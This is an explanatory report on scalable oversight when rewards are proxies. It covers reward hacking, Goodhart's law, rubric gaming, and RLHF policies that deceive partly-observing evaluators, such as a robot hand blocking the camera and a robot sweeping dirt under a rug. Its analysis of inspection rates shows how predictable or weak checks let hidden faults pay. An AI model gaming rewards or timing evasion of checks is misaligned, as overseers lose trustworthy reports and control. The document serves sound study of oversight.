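# Scalable oversight when feedback is only a proxy: how an imperfect measure of success misdirects a trained system

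## The cleaning robot and the problem of cheap feedback

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system well when people cannot carefully check everything it does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an influential early statement of the problem. Its running example is a fictional robot that cleans an office with ordinary cleaning tools. The robot should throw away things that probably belong to nobody, such as a stray candy wrapper, and put aside things that somebody may want back, such as a stray phone. Asking the people in the office whether they have lost anything would settle most doubtful cases, but they will put up with the question only so often, so the robot has to learn the difference mostly from signals that are easier to get.

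The example is deliberately simple. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, presented the paper as an attempt to ground a largely speculative debate in real machine learning research, and the robot in the example doesn't need to be smarter than its owners. Anyone in the office could tell a phone from a wrapper, but nobody has time to stand by the robot and do so.

### How a score shapes the robot

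The robot learns by reinforcement learning (RL). It tries to clean the office, some procedure scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the robot to make the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called the reward, and the robot's way of choosing actions, which training changes, is called its policy. No programmer has to write a rule about phones. If the trained robot puts phones aside, it is usually because attempts in which it did so scored higher than those in which it didn't.

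What the score measures therefore matters a great deal. The true objective is the result that the people responsible for the office want, as they would judge it with enough time and information. Amodei and colleagues express it as how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking over the result in detail. Such an inspection is a careful evaluation, in which the inspector lifts the rug, looks through the bin and asks around about missing property.

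Suppose (the figures are invented) that an inspection takes three hours and that the robot needs 10,000 attempts to learn. Inspecting every attempt would take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of one person's full-time work. The designers therefore settle for a quicker check. They could record whether the user seems happy on seeing the office, which takes a person a few seconds, or have a camera check for visible dirt on the floor, which takes no human attention. Each is a proxy, a quicker measure that stands in for the true objective.

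Every step down loses information. A user who walks in at nine and smiles has seen the floor and would have seen a smashed vase, but has not yet missed the phone. The camera gives the same reading whether the robot put the phone on a lost-property shelf or in the bin with the wrappers, so under the camera check both attempts earn full reward. Training on that reward does not favor the shelf, and it favors the bin if the designers also reward speed and the bin is closer.

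### What slips through the gap

Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to worry about the gap between the easily obtained signal and the real aim, each corresponding to a different kind of damage.

One problem is side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because the straight path across the room is quicker. A detailed inspection would penalize the robot for this, but a measure of dirt on the floor may not. The designers can add a penalty for knocking over vases, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls, and many other things that nobody thought to list. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives the robot no incentive to protect the rest. Throwing the phone in the bin is the same kind of harm, because the floor is clean and the measure does not count the lost phone.

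The other is reward hacking, or scoring well on the proxy through behaviour that defeats the true objective. In this case the floor stays dirty. The robot covers a mess with something opaque, disables its own vision so that it detects no messes, or hides when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new ones. A camera check would miss a mess under the rug, but an inspector who lifted the rug would find it.

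Both problems can arise even with enough inspectors, since a designer with unlimited time can still write down a bad objective. The paper claims only that easily collected signals make both problems worse, because they replace a check that might have caught them. That check can also fail, for example if an inspector forgets to look under the rug.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy with a good track record can still fail once a robot is rewarded for it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a designer who notices that a robot's success in cleaning an office is ordinarily proportional to how fast it uses cleaning supplies. Bleach is easy to meter, so the designer rewards the robot for using it. The robot may then use more bleach than the job needs, or pour it down the drain.

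The earlier data contained no warning of this. Bleach consumption tracked cleaning because people used bleach only for cleaning and gained nothing by wasting it, but the reward made wasting it beneficial. A correlation found in past behaviour may not hold after training, because training is meant to produce behaviour that nobody has observed yet.

Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people try to use them for control. The familiar wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) apply the law to a proxy much like the user's smile. User-reported satisfaction is easy to collect and may be a good guide to whether a system benefits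 society in the long run. But they warn that a system trained with RL to maximise it may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

The law doesn't specify how much training a given proxy can take before the correlation fails. A small reward for using bleach might do no harm, and the paper states the law for measures under strong optimisation. The law also doesn't imply that every bad proxy is the designer's own mistake, a view that Amodei and colleagues consider and reject because the failures have general causes. For instance, a robot can confirm that an office is clean only through imperfect perception, however competent its designer is.

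### Wrong, unaffordable or badly learned

When a robot does harm its designer never intended, the mistake can lie at different points in the design. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the mistake was made.

The designer may have written down the wrong objective. For example, if the designer rewards a cleaning robot for using bleach, even perfect learning from infinite data would lead it to pour bleach down the drain.

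The designer may instead know the right objective, or at least whom to ask, but cannot practically ask often. The lost phone is an example of this problem, which the paper classifies as scalable oversight.

The objective may also be right but the learning poor, because the training data were too few or badly chosen, or the model was too limited to represent what it needed to. A robot trained on factory floors might bring harsh chemicals into an office, and one that has never come across a pet might wash it with soap. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, use a later name, goal misgeneralisation, for cases where a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In their example, an agent learned to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

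When the right objective is too hard to evaluate often, the designer still has to train the robot on something. This pushes the designer towards one of the other two faults, a wrong objective or too little data. If the camera check fills in for the missing inspections, the robot learns from a wrong objective, and the designer's knowledge of the right one makes no difference to the resulting policy. If the designer refuses all proxies and trains only on the few inspected attempts, the objective is right, but the robot learns very slowly or extrapolates badly from the small sample. The paper partly acknowledges this overlap when it lists limited supervision, "to a lesser extent", among the problems of having the wrong objective.

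Scalable oversight is worth treating as its own category because it has a different remedy. A designer with only a wrong objective has nothing to check it against, but one who has the right objective and can evaluate it only occasionally can use those evaluations where they matter most. Methods for doing this are called semi-supervised RL, meaning reinforcement learning in which the true reward is available on only a small share of attempts.

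It is harder to diagnose a failure from a system's behaviour than the scheme suggests. Ji and colleagues describe a language model that learned from human ratings to be helpful, honest and harmless, but sometimes gives harmful detail anyway. The same output could result from the model generalising badly from sound ratings, or from raters having incentives to score helpful-looking answers highly even when they included harmful detail. In the second case, the model is doing exactly what it was rewarded for.

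### Why the bill keeps coming back

In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues say that their discussion of semi-supervised RL draws heavily on an informal essay that one of them, Paul Christiano, wrote in 2016. The essay is the source of their picture of a reliable but rarely visible reward, supplemented by easily obtained hints about it.

In *Efficient feedback*, an essay now on the Arbital website, Christiano had already explained why human feedback is so expensive. In image classification, people label a set of pictures once and many models can learn from the same labels. Feedback on behaviour is harder to reuse because it applies to what one particular system does. Christiano's example is a question-answering system that improves by having people score its answers. As the system changes, it gives different answers, so people have to keep scoring them throughout training. Similarly, one collection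 of photographs of dirty floors could serve every office-cleaning robot, but an inspector's report describes what one policy did at one stage of its training. By next week the policy may be leaving messes in different places. In *Reward engineering*, Christiano concluded that anyone who wants to apply RL to goals that depend on expensive human feedback will probably need complex proxies for that feedback.

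### Work that nobody can judge

In 2016, scalable oversight was about the expense of feedback, but the term's meaning has since changed. By 2018, Christiano and colleagues were writing about tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot take in enough of what is going on in such tasks to judge the work, except perhaps by waiting years for the results. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, and still cited the 2016 paper for the idea. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the tasks in question as ones that people struggle "by definition" to evaluate. Engels (2025), in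 *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, leaves humans out of the definition and describes a process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

The alignment researcher Jan Leike explains the motive for the shift in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. As AI progresses, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays roughly the same. In the robot example, this would mean that the inspector couldn't tell whether the work was good, however many hours they spent checking under the rug.

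Even so, research on the later problem tends to reintroduce the most trusted source of feedback. Bowman and colleagues tested oversight with a design called sandwiching, in which the model is better at a task than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then judge the result. A small first trial replaced the experts with an answer key, which was needed to measure any improvement. People who could question a chat assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

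Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the emphasis on incomprehensible work misses the more central case. In this case, people could understand any one of an AI's actions with enough time, but the AI takes too many actions for them to study each one that closely. A project must therefore set an oversight budget per action, which determines how subtle a bad action can be before reviewers miss it. No project will spend anywhere near its total funds on reviewing a single action, so some bad actions will get through that a full investigation would have exposed.

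Shlegeris also argues that much of the danger comes from early powerful models that are not far above human ability. Such a model could plausibly get a harmful action past a reviewer with twenty minutes, but it is hard to believe that it could hide one from an investigation that used the whole project's budget. Shlegeris concedes that this distinction disappears for actions too subtle to detect on any budget.

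Considering the cost of feedback also changes what researchers would want to find out. If larger models learn more from each example, the best plan may be to collect far fewer judgements and spend much more on each. Scarce judgements and slow judgements also become separate problems. An inspector who can check only two offices a day limits how many judgements the robot gets, while an inspector whose reports arrive a week late is judging a policy that training has already replaced. One reader of the essay asked what it could mean to understand a single action, such as one left turn in a maze, apart from the plan it belongs to. The answer in the discussion was that a reviewer only has to be able to tell how good the proposed solution is, without knowing the best one.

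Recent experience with software supports Shlegeris. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI now writes at least 75% of their new code. They argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds experts' understanding. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. Comments per line is a crude proxy for attention, but we would expect it to fall if reviewers were running out of time. The fall is little evidence about work that experts could not follow however much time they had, which remains a concern. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) allows for both problems. It says that people may be unable to give accurate feedback, that the system may fool them, or that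 they could give correct feedback with enough effort but not at scale. *LLM Wardens* (2026) likewise names both the volume of output and the complexity of the tasks.

From here on, this report uses "scalable oversight" in its 2016 sense of supervising a system well when careful evaluation cannot cover everything it does. This definition assumes that careful evaluation is feasible at least occasionally and comes close to measuring the true objective. That assumption is less secure when an evaluator can be fooled even with plenty of time, because the careful evaluation then starts to behave like another proxy.

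## Choosing a proxy and finding what it leaves out

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers mostly chose among five kinds of proxy. Some wrote programs to check results, such as tests for code. Others trained a reward model to predict how an evaluator would judge an attempt, or had a language model grade the attempt against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Developers also paid people to rate results, and recorded what users did after receiving them.

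| Proxy | Cost | Coverage | Typical omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic checks | Very low per attempt, once someone has written the checks | Tasks with a definite right answer | Anything without a check, such as readability |
| Learned reward models | Many ratings at the start, then little per attempt | Broad, including style and tone | Qualities that the ratings did not reflect |
| AI judges with rubrics | One or more model calls per attempt, dearer with a stronger judge | Open-ended work, one criterion at a time | Faults that no criterion mentions |
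| Human ratings | Seconds to hours of a person's time | Most things a rater can perceive | Whatever the rater lacks the time or knowledge to check |
| User behaviour | Very low, once a product has users | Real use on a large scale | Users who do not react, other people, and later effects |

The office camera that checks for visible dirt is a programmatic check. The designers could also train a reward model on old inspection reports, have a language model compare photographs with a checklist, ask the staff for a rating each morning, or count complaints. Complaints would eventually include the lost phone, which the camera misses, but probably not a dusty shelf that nobody looks at.

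### Programs that check the answer

When DeepSeek trained a model to reason, it based the rewards on simple rules. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that for mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of this training because it had found them open to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

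The rules also left out readability. A version trained on them alone improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model lost no reward for mixing languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance.

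Tests for code have larger gaps. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, with solutions graded by automated tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written solutions without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. That figure is already adjusted for strict reviewing, since the same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written solutions that the projects had adopted.

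Some of the rejected solutions were untidy or ignored the project's standards, others broke code elsewhere, and some did not fix the original problem. A test suite can miss all of these faults. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get, so the proportion rejected may be lower for newer systems.

Tests can also reject good work. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, and others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. Software engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while an AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. This was the largest difference between the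 two reviews, perhaps because a missing check is harder to notice than a wrong one.

### Graders that give an opinion

Many requests have no answer key. DeepSeek used reward models for these, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final RL stage, because it found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. It trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared. That model compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length. These precautions make the reward model less likely to favour an answer for its position or length, but they only help with biases the designers already know about.

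By 2026 DeepSeek had stopped using reward models that output a single score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system in which the model being trained also grades answers using rubrics, and DeepSeek needs only a small set of human annotations. But a model that overlooks a fault when writing an answer may well overlook the same fault when grading one.

A rubric replaces a vague judgement with a list of weighted criteria. A judge decides whether each criterion holds, and the reward is the weight of the good properties present and bad properties absent, divided by the total weight. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model this way on medical and science questions. They then had three stronger AI judges from different companies compare its answers with the original model's.

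On the medical questions, the judges preferred the trained model for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model for 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about one point more complete than the original model's, but nearly three points less concise and 0.85 points less factually correct.

The rubrics likely explain the decline. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. The evidence does not prove that this imbalance caused the decline, because it is correlational and the final verdict also came from AI judges.

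This result came from training with a judge that agreed with the stronger panel on about 92% of criteria. With a cheaper judge, which agreed on 76–82%, the loss of overall quality was at least twice as large. A better judge therefore helps, but even a perfect one cannot apply a criterion that nobody wrote. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal and proposes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out criteria at random during training. This makes any single criterion harder to exploit but cannot supply a missing one. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubric before training.

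People can judge almost anything they can see, but thorough judgement is slow. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts took over an hour on average to make each comparison, and they agreed with one another 71% of the time. A faster and cheaper automated grader agreed with them almost as often, 66% of the time. By Goodhart's law, however, that agreement may decline once a system is trained against the grader.

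Graders who see only the finished product can fail to tell whether it works. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) paired research ideas that people had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who read only the final text rated the untested version higher in 10 of 26 pairs.

Data on user behaviour costs even less to collect, but most users leave no explicit reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot at Meta partly on "Love" reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. The team chose this signal because it was easy to interpret, common enough in total, and associated with users still being active in their second week. In a live test, the version that gave Love reactions the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline.

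The same version scored lower on helpfulness and safety. When the team optimized too strongly for the signal, the chatbot began to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Filtering the training data made little difference, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to make up for this.

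In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, turns its users' responses into rewards. A programmer who accepts a change can usually tell whether it works now, but may not find out for months that it is hard to maintain.

DeepSeek's 2025 approach seems a sensible default. A designer can use rules where they cover most of what matters, use graders for the rest, and train less against the graders. But in the robot's case, even a perfectly accurate rule can produce a bad result.

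### What a lost phone costs

Suppose an office floor holds 95 pieces of rubbish and 5 belongings. The proxy gives the robot 1 point for each item it clears. A careful evaluation gives 1 point for each piece of rubbish removed and 1 for each belonging set aside, but subtracts 50 for each belonging thrown away. The robot can bin everything, or it can sort the items, which is slower and leaves ten items on the floor.

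| Behaviour | Proxy score | Careful evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Bin everything | 100 | 95 − 250 = −155 |
| Remove 86 pieces of rubbish and set aside 4 belongings | 90 | 90 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The proxy correctly scores sorting above doing nothing, so a designer who compared only those two policies would find no fault with it. But binning everything scores 10 points more than sorting, so training on the proxy favours the worst of the three policies.

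The exact figure of 50 matters little. If each lost belonging subtracts c points, binning everything is worth 95 − 5c. This is less than the 90 points for sorting once c is above 1, and once c is above 19 it is negative, so the office would be better off without the robot. If only one item in a hundred were a belonging, c would have to exceed 99 before binning everything was worse than having no robot. A rare omission can therefore be tolerable if it does little harm, but most people would consider losing a phone far worse than leaving 99 candy wrappers uncollected.

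Partial repairs may not change the ranking. Suppose four of the belongings are phones and the fifth is a folded note that somebody needs. The designers install a camera that recognises phones and subtract 50 points for each phone in the bin. The robot can now quickly set the phones aside and bin everything else, including the note. This policy scores 100 on the new proxy, but its true value is 49. That is far better than −155 but still below the 90 for careful sorting, and training still favours the faster policy.

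### Why the missing attributes suffer

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem in a general form. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility, U, increases with each one. Resources are limited, so only combinations that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, where s is the state of the world and C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, b_i.

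The person gives the robot a proxy that includes only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually, through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible.

Theorem 1 states that if the world settles in a final state under this process, every unnamed attribute ends at its lowest possible value. To prove this by contradiction, suppose that some unnamed attribute is still above its minimum in the final state. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a named attribute. The new state would be feasible and score higher on the proxy, so the earlier state could not have been final.

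In the office, the robot's time is limited. Sorting belongings takes time that it could use to clear more items, and the proxy gives it no credit for sorting, so it can fail to set phones aside even if it has no goal of getting rid of them.

The theorem does not show that the final state is bad, since an attribute the proxy omits might be harmless at its lowest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the danger with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Total value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, and the two attributes in the proxy stay equal to each other, as do the two it omits, the totals are as follows.

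| Each named attribute | Each unnamed attribute | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the proxy and the total rise together, because revenue and engagement start so low that they merit more resources, and optimizing the proxy shifts resources to them. After 5, each further gain takes more from the total than it adds. The total falls to 14.1, lower than at the start, although the proxy has increased throughout.

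The loss stops there only because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. First, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. Second, at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, fully optimising any continuous, strictly increasing proxy that omits an attribute leaves the person with utility of u or less, however low u is. The converse also holds, so without compactness the guarantee fails for at least some proxies.

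The argument builds on the earlier proof. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. Starting from that state, the robot can lower an unnamed attribute and raise a named one, as long as the unnamed attribute has room to fall. This raises the proxy score above that of any acceptable state, so a robot that keeps raising the proxy must end up outside the acceptable set.

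The first condition does not always hold. If two attributes can add up to at most 10 and utility is their sum, a robot could keep raising one and lowering the other by the same amount, and the person would lose nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace the losses to cases where an attribute becomes less valuable, or takes more resources to improve, as it increases. They measure this with sensitivity, the extra utility from an attribute divided by the extra resources it uses. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). It is 0.5 at a value of 1 and about 0.07 at a value of 7, which is why the early shift of resources increases utility.

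Theorem 2 applies in the limit, where the robot has raised the proxy as far as possible. It does not imply that every incomplete proxy is harmful from the start, or that ordinary training goes far enough to cause harm. The system in the recommendation example would have succeeded if its designers had stopped at 5.

### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

One remedy in the paper makes the robot keep every unnamed attribute at its current value. Any rise in a suitable proxy is then a real improvement, because nothing else has changed. In the recommendation example, however, the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and all the resources are already in use. If the last two cannot change, the total stays at 16, which prevents both the fall to 14.1 and the rise to 20.

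Attributes that nobody has listed are also hard to protect. Amodei and colleagues consider a general penalty for changing the environment. If the penalty depends on how much the environment differs from its starting state, a robot has a reason to resist changes that people make. The designers could instead compare the result with what would have happened had the robot stood still, but standing still is not always harmless, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. They would also have to decide what counts as a change. Depending on how they describe the room, a spinning fan is either constantly changing or not changing at all. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a system might learn the penalty across many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

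Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. This isn't enough if the robot might destroy a great deal of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. In that worst case, the best policy is to switch the robot off immediately.

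They therefore assume that the robot is efficient and lowers unnamed attributes only to free resources for named ones. Under this assumption, if the proxy names the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small increases in the proxy are guaranteed to increase true utility. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to step in before the guarantee stops holding. In the recommendation example, it was right to name the two attributes that started at 1, and the person should intervene when all four reach 5.

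Combining the remedies works better. At each step, the person names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps the others fixed. In the example, the robot would start with one attribute at 1 and one at 7. Their squares add up to 50, so it does best by bringing both to 5, which raises the total from 16 to 18. Doing the same with the other two raises the total to 20, the highest possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method reaches the best feasible state if utility and the resource limit are suitably curved.

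The person still needs to know how much each attribute matters at each stage, including those missing from the proxy, and in practice has to learn this from careful evaluations. A few evaluations spread across training are therefore likely to be more useful than the same number at the beginning, when nobody knows which attributes the robot will sacrifice.

### Rewarding a step instead of the result

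A proxy can also reward something that the designers want only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for such a means can ruin the result. Its example has a waiting state worth 0, an intermediate step worth −1, and a goal worth a large reward, M. After reaching the goal, the system returns to the waiting state and usually stays there for a long time before it can try again.

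Suppose M is 100 and each wait lasts 100 rounds on average. A full cycle takes 102 rounds and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per round. Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the intermediate step a reward of M/20, which is 5, instead of −1. Completing the cycle then earns about 1.03 proxy points per round, but staying at the intermediate step earns 5 per round. A system trained on this proxy stays there and never reaches the goal. Its true score is −1 per round, the lowest possible average.

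The example is so fragile because the system can reach the valuable state only rarely but can stay in or return to the intermediate state without limit. The same could be true of the lost-property shelf. The designers want owners to get their belongings back, but an owner collects a phone only once. If the robot earns a small reward each time it puts a phone on the shelf, it can keep earning rewards by taking the phone down and putting it back.

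Designers often reward progress on purpose because frequent rewards speed up learning. In an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its goal learned to circle the goal without arriving. A reward model can also learn to reward progress by accident. A person comparing two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that looks more likely to end well, but a common training method treats that preference as a judgement of what has already happened. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) in which an agent trained with a learned reward model played the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to use a ladder to get a key, but the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

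The theorem about small rewards applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version to later work. Rewards for progress can also be safe if designed properly. For example, if the robot loses as much reward for taking a phone off the shelf as it gains for putting it there, it cannot gain reward by repeatedly removing and replacing the phone.

### A procedure for listing omissions

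Designers can look for most of these problems before training starts. They will miss the ones nobody thinks of, but they can make the search more systematic. The steps below use as their example the proxy that gives the robot 1 point for each item it clears.

1. Write down everything that a careful evaluator would look at, including things that should stay as they are. For the office, this includes dirt, rubbish, belongings, furniture, electrical sockets and noise. Past rejections and complaints are a good source, as the maintainers' reasons for rejecting code were.

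2. For each entry, imagine two results that differ only in that respect, and work out the proxy score of both. A phone on the shelf and a phone in the bin each earn 1 point, so the proxy omits the safety of belongings. Dirt that the robot has hidden from the grader also belongs on the list, although it needs a different remedy.

3. Mark the omissions that compete with something the proxy rewards. Sorting takes time that the robot could spend clearing more items, so training will push against it. The proxy also ignores the pictures on the wall, but the robot gains nothing by moving them unless they are in its way.

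4. Estimate how bad each omission could get, how often it would arise, and when it would cancel out the benefit of having the robot. For five belongings among a hundred items, that happens at a cost of 19 points each.

5. Look at what the proxy does reward. Check whether the robot could collect any of the points repeatedly without finishing the job. If nearly all the points are for things that should be present, add some for things that should be absent.

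6. Decide how to handle each serious omission. The designers can add it to the proxy, forbid the robot to touch the thing in question, or reserve some careful evaluations for it. They should go through the list again as the policy changes, because a robot that has become faster or more skilful may start to sacrifice things that it previously left alone.

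## When the proxy depends on what an evaluator can see

A person who knows what they want can still reward the wrong behaviour if they see only part of the result. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot trained to grasp a ball. People picked the better attempt from pairs of short video clips, and the robot trained against a reward model built from their choices. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, so that on video it appeared to be grasping the ball.

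The evaluators rightly cared about the grasp, whereas the office camera doesn't register lost phones at all. Anyone looking from the side would have seen the gap. OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The fix was simple because somebody had spotted the trick and the evaluators lacked only one piece of information.

Amodei and colleagues had already listed partly observed goals as a source of reward hacking. They noted that most RL research assumed a system receives its true reward directly.

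### How often to lift the rug

Suppose (again with invented figures) that an evaluator glances at the office after each visit and gives the robot 1 point if the floor looks clean and 0 if it doesn't. Cleaning leaves the floor looking clean 90% of the time, because some stains won't come out. Sweeping the dirt under the rug leaves the floor looking clean 99% of the time, though the dirt is still in the office. Sweeping dirt under the rug therefore earns 0.99 points on average, compared with 0.90 for cleaning, so training favours it.

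Now suppose the evaluator lifts the rug on a random share q of visits and gives 0 for any dirt underneath. Real cleaning still earns 0.90, since there is nothing to find. Sweeping earns points only when nobody lifts the rug, so its average falls to 0.99(1 − q). Real cleaning wins when

0.99(1 − q) < 0.90, which means q > 1 − 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.091.

Checking one visit in ten is therefore enough, even though nine out of ten instances of hidden dirt go unnoticed.

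The threshold rises when honest work looks worse. If real cleaning left the floor looking clean only 60% of the time, the evaluator would have to lift the rug on more than 39% of visits. A larger penalty lowers the threshold. If the robot lost 10 points whenever the evaluator found hidden dirt, checking about 0.8% of visits would be enough. But an honest robot would also lose 10 points whenever the evaluator wrongly accused it.

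The robot must also be unable to predict the checks. An evaluator who lifts the rug every Monday checks 20% of working days, more than twice the threshold. But a robot that cleans on Mondays and sweeps dirt under the rug on the other four days earns 0.972 on average, which still beats the honest robot. Any other cue that reveals a check would have the same effect, such as an inspector who always arrives earlier than the usual evaluator.

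Finally, the evaluator has to recognise hidden dirt when they see it. If they recognise it in a share d of their checks, sweeping earns 0.99(1 − qd), and they need to check more than 9.1%/d of visits for cleaning to earn more. If d is below 9.1%, sweeping earns more even if they lift the rug every time.

Two human studies from 2026 suggest that evaluators can be poor at recognizing errors. In one of them, *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct assessments. An office inspector with the same error rates would need to check about 26% of visits to make cleaning a better choice than sweeping dirt out of sight, because the inspector would miss some hidden dirt and wrongly fault some clean offices.

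For *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read text from 29 matched pairs of sessions and judged whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to work. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance, and their majority vote identified none of the 15 compliant responses. The study was small and the task was deliberately hard. Still, the raters could see only text, much like someone judging a floor by its appearance.

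### What training learns from a partial view

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the general case in which evaluators see only part of an attempt. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that produced the robot hand's trick and that AI companies widely use to train chatbots.

Let s stand for everything that happens in an attempt, and G(s) for its true value. The evaluator sees only an observation, O(s), such as a video or the visible floor. From this they form a belief, which gives a probability B(s′ | O(s)) to each possible course of events s′. The value they expect is then

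G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

where the sum runs over every s′. When they compare two attempts, they are more likely to choose the one with the higher expected value, and the larger the difference, the more likely they are to choose it.

Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Given enough comparisons, it therefore learns G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. Training then optimizes the policy for its average G_obs, called J_obs, although the designers wanted to optimize it for its average G, called J.

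The evaluator can be wrong in either direction. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of an attempt as the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimation error as the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. For any policy, averaging over its attempts gives

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation.

Suppose training produces a policy that looks best but isn't. Compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left side of the equation is larger. The right side must be larger too, which means the evaluator overestimates more, underestimates less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy looks better by increasing overestimation, and *overjustification* when a policy reduces underestimation but does worse on the true objective. They prove in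 Theorem 4.5 that when each course of events always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of the two.

Sweeping dirt under the rug is deceptive inflation. If the evaluator assumes that every clean-looking floor is clean, the average overestimation is 0 for real cleaning and 0.99 for sweeping.

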